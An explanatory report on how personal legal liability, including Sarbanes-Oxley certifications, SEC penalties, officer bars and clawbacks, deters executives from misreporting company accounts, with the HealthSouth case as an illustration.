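# Personal legal liability as a deterrent to executive misreporting

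## When the threat of a penalty deters misreporting

Personal legal liability for misreporting means that executives, and not only their companies, can lose money, their careers or their liberty over false accounts. Most of the American rules come from the securities laws of the 1930s and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act required chief executives (CEOs) and chief financial officers (CFOs) to certify their companies' reports, and it set prison terms for those who knowingly certify false ones. Lawmakers hoped the threat would deter false reporting.

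Misreporting covers any company accounts or related statements that are materially false or misleading, whether or not anyone proves fraud. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would care about it.

### Why an executive would publish false accounts

A public company publishes quarterly and annual accounts. The CFO's finance staff prepare them, a committee of the board of directors oversees the work, and an outside accounting firm audits the annual figures. The Richmond Fed's *Accounting for Corporate Behavior* lists the board and the auditor among the tools that restrain managers, none of which removes the basic problem that managers run a business other people own.

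Company accounts rely on estimates, which gives managers room to mislead. A company records a sale when it earns the money, which may be well before the cash arrives, and it must estimate the value of things it has not sold. United Parcel Service (UPS) valued one asset at $2 billion in 2019 although its own analysis indicated a sale price of no more than $650 million, according to *The SEC Must Hold Individuals Accountable for Corporate Misconduct* (Schiffrin, 2025), written for the advocacy group Better Markets. Accrual-based earnings management shifts reported profit through estimates, while real earnings management shifts it by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending before the quarter ends. A restatement is a correction to accounts a company has already published. Researchers often treat restatements as a sign of misreporting, though honest mistakes lead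 to them too.

Executives can gain a lot from misreporting. Their bonuses often depend on reaching a profit or revenue target. A higher share price raises the value of their own stock, and they may sell some of it before the truth comes out. Good figures may also save the job of a CEO whose company is failing. In August 2026 a federal court ruled largely against Brian Hutchison, the former CEO of RTI Surgical Holdings, in a fraud case involving quarterly targets. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026), the company shipped customers' orders early to reach its revenue figures, and Hutchison knew that this put future revenue at risk. The orders were genuine, but the court faulted the failure to tell investors enough about the practice.

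### Who enforces the rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what public companies tell investors, brought the RTI case. It is one of three kinds of enforcer, which differ in what they must prove and what they can take from a defendant. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main securities fraud provision, requires proof of scienter, a state of mind of either intent or severe recklessness. *Slouching Towards Monell* explains that lawyers have never agreed on how to decide whether an organisation, rather than a person, has that state of mind.

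| Enforcement | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What an executive can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The SEC, in civil proceedings | That a violation is more likely than not; scienter for section 10(b) fraud, less for some other violations | Money, and the right to serve as an officer or director of a public company |
| Criminal | The Department of Justice | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including a guilty state of mind | Liberty, and money |
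| Private | Shareholders, usually suing together in a class action | That the claim is more likely than not true; scienter for section 10(b) fraud | Damages, unless the company or its insurer pays them |

### The deterrence condition

The standard account of how such threats work comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people offend when they expect to do better by offending than by spending their time and resources on something else. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their benefits and costs. Becker writes the value a person expects from an offence as

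EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the satisfaction the person gets from a given sum. With probability p the offender keeps Y but pays f; otherwise the offender keeps Y and pays nothing. For someone indifferent to risk, who values each dollar equally, the expression shrinks to Y − pf. If G is what the false report brings the executive beyond what honest accounts would have brought, a calculating executive refrains when

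p × f > G

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its cost to the person punished. Besides fines, that cost includes prison time, which Becker measures as the earnings the prisoner forgoes plus the value he or she places on lost freedom and consumption. The same sentence therefore costs a highly paid executive more than it costs a clerk.

Suppose that false accounts would bring a CFO $2 million, that the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, and that punishment would cost the CFO $10 million. The expected penalty is $1 million, which is less than the gain, so the CFO misreports. To change that decision, the authorities must raise the chance of punishment above 20 per cent or its cost above $20 million. If an insurer covers $6 million of the original $10 million, the CFO's expected penalty falls to $400,000, and the chance of punishment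 would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter the CFO.

The threat of a penalty deters only a person who knows the rule, foresees being caught, has something to lose, bears the loss personally and will still be there when the penalty is imposed. Executives usually know that false accounts are illegal, but where a figure rests on judgement they may not know at what point an optimistic estimate becomes a false one. Deterrence also depends on the executive's own estimate of the chance of being caught. Becker says he does not assume perfect knowledge, and a CEO who is sure that next quarter's sales will make up the shortfall may put the risk near zero, whatever the true odds.

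The other three assumptions concern the loss. A fine does little to deter someone who has no assets left to take. Companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal costs and liabilities (indemnification) and buy directors' and officers' insurance for the same purpose. This is how the CFO in the example avoids paying $6 million. Cases also take years, and by the time one ends, the executive may have sold the stock and retired.

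### Why certainty matters more than severity

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling f, but criminologists find that people do not behave that way. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters far more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

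Some of the best evidence concerns long prison sentences. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Offenders with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar offenders with one, a real but small effect for so large a threat. In Florida, where punishment becomes much harsher at 18, researchers found no detectable drop in offending at that birthday. In a field trial on unpaid court fines, by contrast, the imminent prospect of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that the first increments of punishment produce most of the deterrence and that lengthening an already long sentence adds little.

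One reason he gives is that much of the harm to the offender comes with the arrest, through disgrace and lost standing, whatever the sentence. This seems to apply well to executives. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department had identified as responsible for misreporting in cases from 1978 to 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93 per cent had lost their jobs. Because the study covers only people the authorities caught, this figure is evidence about the size of f but not about p.

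Becker offers another explanation, based on attitudes to risk. If the probability of conviction, p, rises and the punishment, f, falls by the same percentage, the expected penalty stays the same but the risk changes. People who dislike risk fear a rare, heavy punishment more than a likely, light one, and the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk. If offenders respond mainly to certainty, offenders as a group like risk. Lawmakers are still tempted to increase severity because it looks cheap. They can lengthen a maximum sentence with only a vote, but raising the chance of conviction requires more investigators and courts. Becker adds that juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case raising f lowers p.

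It is less clear how far these findings apply to company accounts. Most of the studies deal with street crime, and a CFO has more to lose from a year in prison than a Florida teenager does, so severity should matter more. Direct evidence on corporate crime is thin. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* reports a review in which Simpson and colleagues pooled ten studies and found that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on offending by companies. But those studies compared companies at a single point in time, and Nagin faults early crime research of that design because it cannot separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), a wider analysis of 58 studies, found that combinations of measures deterred consistently. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies,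 and not in every type of study.

### Whether to punish the person or the company

The evidence on companies bears on a long-running dispute over whether to penalize companies or their managers. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, and his counsel Bradley Bondi argued in a 2008 law review article, which Schiffrin quotes at length, that fines on companies punish the wrong people. In a typical accounting fraud, managers deceive the shareholders, who then bear the fine because they own the company. Managers who commit fraud already know that exposure would wreck the share price. If that does not deter them, Atkins and Bondi reasoned, the added threat of a company fine probably won't either. They also warned that a big corporate settlement may satisfy the SEC's wish for publicity and lead it not to pursue the managers.

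The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and William Carney gave this argument its economic form in 1992. As Spindler (2017) summarises it in *Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia*, managers tend to inflate accounts when the company is doing badly and their jobs are already at risk. A fine on the company does little to deter such managers, because it comes after the fraud is discovered, when they expect to be gone anyway. The same reasoning weakens the case for some personal penalties, though Atkins and Bondi do not dwell on this. Dismissal does little to deter a CEO who will lose the job if the true figures come out, so only prison, a ban from office or the loss of savings can still be a deterrent.

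Spindler's own answer is that shareholders are not bystanders, because they decide how to pay the manager. In his model a company turns out to be either valuable or worthless. Effort by the manager improves the odds, but shareholders cannot observe effort and can induce it only by granting stock. Stock also gives the manager a reason to pass off a worthless company as valuable and sell some shares before buyers learn the truth. The regulator then fines whoever still holds shares. Shareholders who foresee the fine will grant stock only if the manager's effort is worth more to them than the fine they expect. If misreporting costs the rest of society E per share, and a fraction π of shareholders sell before the truth emerges, the right fine per share is

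l = E / (1 − π)

The division makes up for the shareholders who sell in time and escape.

This is optimal deterrence in a limited sense, which Spindler calls second best. Some misreporting continues, because a fine high enough to end it could also end the stock grants that make managers work. The model assumes that the regulator catches every lie, and Spindler concedes that E is hard to measure. He does not test whether punishing the manager directly would do better, although he lists reasons for doubt: managers may lack the money to pay, courts make mistakes, and insurance or indemnification may cover the penalty. In the earlier *Vicarious Liability for Bad Corporate Governance* (2011), Spindler showed that fraud can arise even when managers serve current shareholders faithfully, because shareholders who sell at the inflated price gain at the buyers' expense.

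The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different points in time. A fine on the company can work early, when a board is designing pay and choosing how closely to watch its managers. Once a CEO is in trouble and has a bad quarter to report, a company fine does little, and the penalty has to threaten the CEO personally to deter misreporting.

Atkins now chairs the SEC, and the agency has moved towards his position. Its staff again follow a 2006 statement on corporate penalties, and the lawyer Ashwin Ram reports that they must first ask whether a penalty would harm the shareholders it is meant to protect. In *Moving Forward Together*, Caroline Crenshaw, then a commissioner, argued that the 2006 approach had misdirected enforcement. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* that actions against public companies fell by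 71 per cent in the 2026 fiscal year. Schiffrin accepts that individuals should answer for fraud but fears that the SEC will drop the corporate fines without charging more executives. When UPS paid $45 million in 2024 to settle the case over its $2 billion asset, the SEC charged no individual, so the company's fine was the only penalty.

### Questions to put to any liability rule

1. What do the CEO and CFO certify, and when is a false certificate a crime?
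2. What can the SEC impose on an executive, and how often does it do so?
3. When shareholders sue, whose money settles the case?
4. With realistic figures for the chance and the cost of punishment, does the expected penalty exceed the gain?
5. Has reporting improved where the legal threat rose?
6. Have executives turned to other ways of managing profit, and have capable people declined to serve?
7. If an AI system prepares the report, can a threatened penalty deter it at all?
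8. Which people answer for a false report that an AI system made?

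## What the CEO and CFO certify and when a false certificate is a crime

A chief executive whose company has published false accounts can usually say that other people prepared them. Finance staff made the entries, an outside auditor approved the annual figures, and the CEO, who may have no training in accounting, signed them. This is a strong defence if a jury believes it, because section 10(b) fraud requires scienter. Bernard Ebbers, the former CEO of WorldCom, told jurors in 2005 that he knew little about accounting and had left it to his CFO.

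Before 2002, officers had to sign the annual report but did not have to state that it was accurate or complete, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002). In June 2002 the SEC proposed requiring such a statement, and it separately ordered the CEOs and CFOs of the 947 largest registered companies to vouch for their latest filings. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30 and requires the CEO and CFO to sign two certificates with each quarterly and annual report. The SEC enforces the Section 302 certificate through civil proceedings, while an officer who signs a false Section 906 certificate can go to prison.

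### The Section 302 certificate

Congress dictated the substance of this certificate, and the SEC put it into force through Rule 13a-14. Under the adopting release, the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each officer certified six things:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing material that readers need in order not to be misled.
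3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition, results and cash flows.
4. The certifying officers are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring material information to them in time for the report. They have designed these controls, tested them within the past 90 days and published their conclusions.
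5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the internal controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.
6. They have stated in the report whether the internal controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The third clause requires more than compliance with accounting rules. The SEC deliberately left out the phrase "in accordance with generally accepted accounting principles", which auditors include in their opinions. Accounts can follow every rule and still give a false picture, and the officers must then ensure that the rest of the report corrects it.

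A CEO who knows nothing of a fraud can still truthfully sign the second and third clauses. The SEC wrote that the reference to knowledge was not meant to change officers' existing obligations. The fourth clause makes the old defence of ignorance harder to use, because a CEO who signs it claims to have a system for finding out, regardless of who prepared the accounts or what software they used. Soon after the Act passed, three Kirkland & Ellis lawyers wrote in *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions* (Business Crimes Bulletin) that executives who have certified such a system will find it hard to tell investigators that available information never reached them.

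The SEC later extended the fourth clause to internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks on the bookkeeping itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a company not yet subject to the internal control rules may leave that language out. The certificate has always had a narrower reach than the fraud laws because it covers only periodic reports, and not press releases or calls with analysts in which an executive misleads investors. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, lists the quarterly report, the annual report and two forms that foreign companies use.

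Lawyers disagree about how much at fault an officer must be to be liable for a false Section 302 certificate. The law professor Marc Steinberg and his co-author A.B. Steinberg read the rule as covering careless officers as well as dishonest ones. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, goes further and sees implied strict liability, which would make an officer liable for a false certificate even without fault. One defendant argued that the rule required only that officers sign a certificate, not that the certificate be true. A federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected that reading in 2016 and held that the SEC can sue over false certificates as well as missing ones, according to Mondaq's *Noteworthy US Securities Litigation*.

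Shareholders have a harder time suing over the same certificate. In August 2023, the federal appeals court in New York treated Section 302 certificates as statements of opinion in a case against officers of a large insurer. According to BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), the shareholders lost because they had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved what they certified or had failed to make a meaningful inquiry. The words "based on my knowledge" therefore protect an honest signer, and probably also a dishonest one if there is no evidence of what they really believed.

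### The Section 906 certificate

The federal criminal code, at 18 U.S.C. 1350, requires the second certificate, which is much shorter. In it, the CEO and CFO certify only that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act and that its information fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results.

| | Section 302 certificate | Section 906 certificate |
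|---|---|---|
| Central promise | To the officer's knowledge, the report is not materially misleading and the finances are fairly presented; the officers also maintain working controls | The report fully complies with reporting law and fairly presents the finances |
| Knowledge qualifier in the text | Yes, for the statements about accuracy | No, but the crime requires knowledge |
| State of mind for liability | Disputed; carelessness may be enough | Knowing that the report does not comply; acting wilfully as well for the higher penalty |
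| Enforcer | The SEC | The Department of Justice |
| Maximum penalty | Civil penalties and other civil orders | $1 million and 10 years for a knowing false certificate; $5 million and 20 years for a wilful one |

According to the Kirkland lawyers, prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for an egregious Section 302 violation, either as mail or wire fraud or under the general criminal provision of the Securities Exchange Act.

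### What the drafting left open

Congress wrote Section 906 quickly, and lawyers immediately found gaps in it. One is that the promise of fair presentation covers only material matters, while the promise that the report "fully complies" has no such limit. SEC rules at the time required companies to disclose certain dealings with insiders above $60,000, a negligible sum for a large company. Read literally, Section 906 would make it a crime for a CEO to sign knowing that the report left out one such transaction worth $70,000. Lawyers writing in Business Crimes Bulletin doubted that courts would accept this reading, given the size of the penalties, and thought prosecutors were unlikely to try it. They could not rule it out, because the text has no general exception for immaterial errors.

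Under Section 906, the maximum penalty rises by ten years in prison and $4 million in fines if the officer acted wilfully rather than just knowingly, but it is difficult to see what wilfulness adds. In most federal crimes, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, and wilfully if they also know that their conduct is unlawful. The Supreme Court drew that line in 1998, in a case about selling guns without a licence. But even the lesser offence under Section 906 requires the officer to know that the report does not meet the legal requirements, and an officer who knows that already knows that the certificate is unlawful.

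Section 906 also sets no penalty for an executive who refuses to sign. Joseph Biden, then a senator and the section's main author, asked the Justice Department about this in October 2002 and had its reply printed in the Congressional Record as part of *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The department said that a wilful failure to file the certificate falls under the general criminal provision of the Exchange Act. It quoted that provision's old maximum of $1 million and ten years, which Sarbanes-Oxley had already raised to $5 million and twenty years. On the department's theory, a wilful refusal could therefore carry the same maximum penalty as a wilfully false certificate.

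Biden also said in the Senate debate that people who act out of ignorance, mistake or "even sloppiness" would not be criminally liable, but he warned executives not to "bury your heads in the sand". Courts applying other criminal statutes have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and the Kirkland lawyers expected them to do the same here. On that reading, a CEO who never asked about a problem is criminally liable only if they were deliberately avoiding the answer, which can be hard to tell from outside.

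### Signatures from below

No CEO of a large company can check its accounts personally, so most ask subordinates for written assurances, known as sub-certifications. The head of finance in each division signs a statement that the division's figures are right and that he or she knows of no fraud or control failure. Heads of business units and the staff who draft the report may sign too. The statements go to the CFO, often through a disclosure committee, a group of senior staff who decide what the company must reveal. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002 but left companies free to design their own procedures.

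The chain can inform senior executives in two ways. A division controller who must sign has a reason to raise any doubts before putting a false statement in writing. If the controller refuses to sign, the executives cannot later claim that they had no warning. In a 2022 checklist, the lawyer Dave Lynn asks whether companies have a plan for such a refusal. He also asks whether they could enhance the "protections that are sought through the process", because companies also use these papers for protection.

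Sub-certifications protect the CEO because the Section 906 offence depends on what the CEO knew, and a file of clean ones is evidence that the CEO knew of nothing wrong. The file also helps to show the meaningful inquiry that mattered in the New York case. The subordinates become the natural people to blame because they have put their names to specific figures. Section 906 does not apply to them for signing an internal form, since it covers only the certificate that the CEO or CFO must give, but they can still face ordinary fraud charges.

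The shield has limits. In an early case the SEC faulted a CEO who had relied on little more than the word of a 27-year-old executive vice president. The Kirkland lawyers warned that even extensive procedures could lead to liability if their intended or foreseeable effect was to keep material problems from the CEO and CFO. More importantly, the chain works only if somebody in it is both honest and informed. If the senior finance staff are running the fraud, every document that reaches the top will look clean, whether or not the CEO knows the truth.

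### HealthSouth and the acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial for a false Section 906 certificate, relied on that argument. He had founded HealthSouth in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1984 and built it into the country's largest chain of rehabilitation hospitals. From about 1996, the company's true earnings repeatedly fell short of Wall Street analysts' expectations. Each quarter, a group of finance staff met to close the gap, which they called "the hole", with false entries they called "dirt".

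Hospitals bill at list prices, but insurers pay less, so a hospital must estimate the difference and deduct it from its revenue. In many of the false entries, HealthSouth's staff understated this deduction, which raised reported profit, and then invented assets to make the books balance. They kept many entries below the size that the auditors, Ernst & Young, would examine. Prosecutors put the total at about $2.7 billion.

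In August 2002 Scrushy and his CFO, Weston Smith, certified HealthSouth's accounts under the new rules. Smith later said he had at first refused to sign but gave in to pressure. In March 2003 he went to the authorities. William Owens, another former CFO, then secretly recorded conversations with Scrushy. All five people who had served as CFO pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, as did ten other former employees. Smith and Owens both admitted certifying false reports and were among the first people convicted under Section 906.

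Scrushy's trial opened in January 2005. The judge, Karon Bowdre, had already rejected his argument that Section 906 was too vague to enforce. The jury considered 36 counts, including conspiracy, securities fraud and false certification. All five finance chiefs testified that Scrushy knew about the scheme. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run it behind his back and were lying to shorten their own sentences. Prosecutors had few documents tying him to the entries, and the recordings were ambiguous. On June 28, 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on every count. Owens later received five years in prison and Smith 27 months.

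Scrushy's undisputed signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but the jury still had to decide whether he knew they were false, and the certificate added almost nothing to the testimony on that question. Three months earlier, a New York jury had heard the same defence from Ebbers, whose former CFO was likewise the main witness against him. That jury convicted Ebbers of securities fraud, conspiracy and false filings for conduct that mostly came before Sarbanes-Oxley, with no Section 906 charge in the case, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. A certificate was therefore neither necessary to convict Ebbers nor sufficient to convict Scrushy, although two trials cannot settle much and Scrushy had the advantage of a hometown jury.

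The certification requirement may have had more effect on the CFOs. Smith's reluctance in August 2002 suggests that having to sign personally, at the risk of prison, can frighten someone who has gone along with a fraud for years. He still signed, but he exposed the scheme seven months later.

The civil courts, where the standard of proof is lower, reached a different result on Scrushy. In 2007 he settled with the SEC for $81 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted an officer-and-director bar. In 2009 Judge Allwin Horn, sitting without a jury in Alabama, heard a suit that shareholders had brought on HealthSouth's behalf. He found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion, far more than he could pay. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 2011. Scrushy went to prison for bribery in an unrelated case.

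### Why prosecutors prefer ordinary fraud charges

Convictions under Section 906 have stayed rare since HealthSouth, and the pleas by Smith and Owens remain the best known. Prosecutors usually charge executives who lie about their accounts with other crimes instead, and the same Act gave them good reasons to do so.

Sarbanes-Oxley created a new crime of securities fraud with a maximum sentence of 25 years, and it raised the maximum for mail and wire fraud from five years to 20. Knowingly certifying a false report carries a maximum of only ten years. Doing so "wilfully", a term whose meaning is uncertain, carries up to 20, the same as wire fraud. The certificate charge is also not much easier to prove. Prosecutors do not have to show a scheme to defraud, but they must still show that the executive knew the report was false, and evidence good enough for that will normally support a fraud charge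 too.

Fraud charges also reach more people and more conduct than Section 906, which covers the one or two people who signed a particular report. A conspiracy charge can cover the controller, the division heads and several years of false quarterly results. Reaching earlier conduct was especially important in the first cases, because the U.S. Department of Justice told its prosecutors that Section 906 applied only to conduct after the Act took effect. By then, HealthSouth's staff had been inventing profits for about six years.

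A blog post by the law firm Stinson Leonard Street describes an indictment that illustrates how narrow the Section 906 offence is. Prosecutors alleged that the accused filed one report with certificates bearing someone else's forged signature, and later signed a false Section 906 certificate himself. They brought Section 906 charges over only some of the false certificates. The firm guessed that the crime requires the wrongdoer to sign, so forging another person's certificate counts only as securities fraud. It also noted that hiding a fraud from the auditors contradicts the Section 302 certificate but not, on its face, the Section 906 certificate.

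### How rarely the SEC relies on the certificate

The SEC hardly ever charges a false certificate alone, even though it does not have to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. If carelessness is enough under Rule 13a-14, a false certificate should be one of its easiest cases. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on how the SEC uses the charge, covering more than two decades of enforcement. A post of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog summarises the results.

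They found that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 alleging that CEOs or CFOs had violated Rule 13a-14. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024. Even if all the certificate cases had fallen in those two years, they would have made up less than 2 per cent of the total, though that total includes cases against brokers and investment advisers, who sign no such certificates. They also found that the SEC has never brought a case on a careless certificate alone, and in over twenty years has apparently brought only one that rested solely on a knowingly false certificate. In nearly every other case, the SEC added the certificate charge to a fraud claim.

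The SEC has settled many claims of careless certification, but if the executive fights, the agency adds a section 10(b) fraud claim. The negligence charge thus serves mainly as a lesser offence that a defendant can accept in a settlement. Zito's review of five years of SEC actions similarly found the agency reluctant to pursue Section 302 claims without underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. Shearman, another law firm, found three cases between 2021 and 2023 in which the SEC charged CEOs over failures of disclosure controls, two of which included false certification. The firm treated these cases as exceptions.

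Most of the executives in the Steinbergs' data ran very small public companies. The Steinbergs call enforcement "nearly nonexistent" against executives at companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest public companies. They think the SEC deliberately spares powerful executives. Marc Steinberg, who once worked in the SEC's enforcement division, makes the same complaint about directors and officers generally in *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Enforcement Based on Deficient Disclosure* (2025).

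Other explanations are possible. The CEO of a small company may approve the entries personally, while the CEO of a large one relies on several layers of sub-certifications and can afford a long legal fight. Small companies also have fewer finance staff and may misreport more often. The low number of cases could even mean that the certificate works and few executives sign false ones, though that would not explain why the SEC so seldom relies on the certificate when it does find misreporting. Whatever the cause, this record gives the CEO of a large company little reason to fear the certificate by itself. The danger comes from a fraud charge, which was already possible before 2002.

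### Fewer certificates a year

The number of certificates may soon fall. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one semiannual report on a new Form 10-S. Fenwick's *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (2026) explains that every company that now reports quarterly could choose this option. A CEO currently signs two certificates with each of four reports a year, or eight in all. If the new form requires the same certificates, the CEO of a company that switches would sign four. The SEC has asked for comments on having officers certify disclosure controls less often, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*.

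Less frequent reporting could strengthen or weaken deterrence. With fewer quarterly targets to miss, there would be fewer occasions for meetings like the one HealthSouth's finance staff held. But a nervous CFO would also face the decision whether to sign less often, and a false figure could stand longer before the next report exposes it. Nicole Boeckmann, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), argued that less frequent disclosure would make it harder for the SEC to catch misstatements in time, and saw a tension with the agency's decision to set up a specialised accounting-fraud unit.

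Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) found that about 99 per cent of the individually filed letters opposed the plan. Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026) reports Atkins's reply that many of the more than 200,000 letters reflected a misunderstanding of the rule, which would give companies a choice. The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

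## What the SEC can impose on an executive and how often it does

In a civil case, the SEC can ask a court to order an executive to obey the law, pay a penalty, hand over the profits of a violation, stop serving as an officer or director of public companies, and return pay. It can impose some of these orders itself in administrative proceedings. For most of them, the degree of fault the SEC must prove depends on the violation it charges. Section 10(b) fraud requires scienter. Carelessness is enough under parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids fraud in the sale of securities, and for a charge that an executive caused the company to keep false books. Only the two clawbacks, which recover pay, can take money from an executive who did nothing wrong.

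### Injunctions, penalties and repayment of gains

An injunction orders the executive not to break the securities laws again. To get one, the SEC must prove a violation and usually persuade the judge that another is reasonably likely. Everyone must already obey these laws, but an executive who breaks them while under an injunction is also in contempt of court. The SEC can also use the injunction as grounds for banning the executive from parts of the securities business.

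Civil penalties for individuals come in three tiers. The lowest applies to any violation. The middle tier requires fraud, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule, and the top tier also requires substantial losses to others or a significant risk of them. In 2025 the ceilings were about $12,000, $118,000 and $236,000 for each violation. If the executive gained more than the ceiling, a court may set the penalty as high as the gain. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in SEC v. Jarkesy, a defendant who contests a fraud penalty has a right to a jury, so the SEC has to bring those cases in federal court. After winning in court, it can still seek industry bans in its own proceedings, according to a January 2026 ruling described in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Prevails Over Advisers' Challenge to In-House Proceedings* (2026).

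Repayment of gains is called disgorgement, which Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss* (2026) defines as giving up the profits attributable to the violation. For an executive, those profits are typically a bonus that the true figures would not have earned, or the extra money from selling stock at an inflated price. In 2020 the Supreme Court limited the remedy to net profits, among other restrictions, and appeals courts then disagreed about whether the SEC also had to show that investors lost money. In June 2026 the Court ruled unanimously in Sripetch v. SEC that the SEC does not (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, 2026). The SEC may yet face a new obstacle, because Justice Thomas questioned whether defendants now have a right to a jury on disgorgement too (Lowenstein Sandler,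 *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss*, 2026).

Repayment alone cannot deter an executive who weighs the gain from misreporting against the expected punishment. It makes the punishment, f, equal to the gain, G, so the expected punishment, p × G, is smaller than the gain unless punishment is certain. If the gain is large, the biggest penalty a court can add is usually equal to the gain. The executive then risks losing twice the gain, and misreporting is still profitable on average unless the chance of punishment exceeds 50 per cent. The SEC's financial remedies therefore need to be combined with non-financial penalties.

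### The bar on serving as an officer or director

The SEC can seek to bar an executive from serving as an officer or director of a public company. A bar requires fraud committed with scienter and conduct that shows the person is unfit to serve. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed the standard from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness" and allowed the SEC to impose bars in its own proceedings. Judges consider how serious the fraud was, the executive's role in it, what he or she stood to gain, and whether he or she is likely to do it again. A bar can last a few years or for life. The SEC obtained bars against 124 people in fiscal 2024.

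The harm from an officer-and-director bar depends on the executive's age and plans. A 45-year-old CFO may lose twenty years of senior pay, while a CEO about to retire loses very little. A barred executive can still run a private company.

### Two ways to take back pay

Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley lets the SEC recover pay from a CEO or CFO when misconduct has led to a restatement, but it does not specify whose misconduct. In SEC v. Jensen, the 2016 decision that also held that certificates have to be true, the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that misconduct by others at the company could be enough, even if the executive committed none. The trial judge had found for the defendants, the former CEO and CFO of Basin Water, a water-treatment company. The SEC had already applied the appeals court's reading to Maynard Jenkins, the former CEO of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto. He agreed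 in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud there.

Shareholders cannot sue under Section 304, and the SEC had used it sparingly by the time of Covington's *SEC Proposes Rules on Clawback Policies* (2015). Congress ordered a broader clawback in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC implemented it twelve years later through Rule 10D-1, which requires stock exchanges to make every listed company adopt a recovery policy. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Highly Anticipated Clawback Rules* describes the mandate as "no-fault", and National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) confirms that it covers simple mistakes as well as misconduct.

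| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | A restatement, large or small, whatever its cause |
| Executive's own fault | Unnecessary under Jensen | Unnecessary |
| Who must repay | The CEO and CFO | All executive officers, including former ones |
| What they repay | All bonuses, incentive pay and stock awards from the 12 months after the false report, plus profits on selling company stock in that period | Incentive pay from the previous three years, but only the part that the corrected figures would not have earned |
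| Who collects | The SEC, on the company's behalf | The company, which the exchange can delist if it fails to act |

Suppose a CFO received a $3 million bonus soon after a false annual report, and the bonus would have been $2.5 million under the correct figures. Rule 10D-1 requires the company to recover $500,000 and forbids it from reimbursing the CFO. If misconduct caused the error, the SEC can use Section 304 to claim the whole $3 million and any profit the CFO made on company stock that year.

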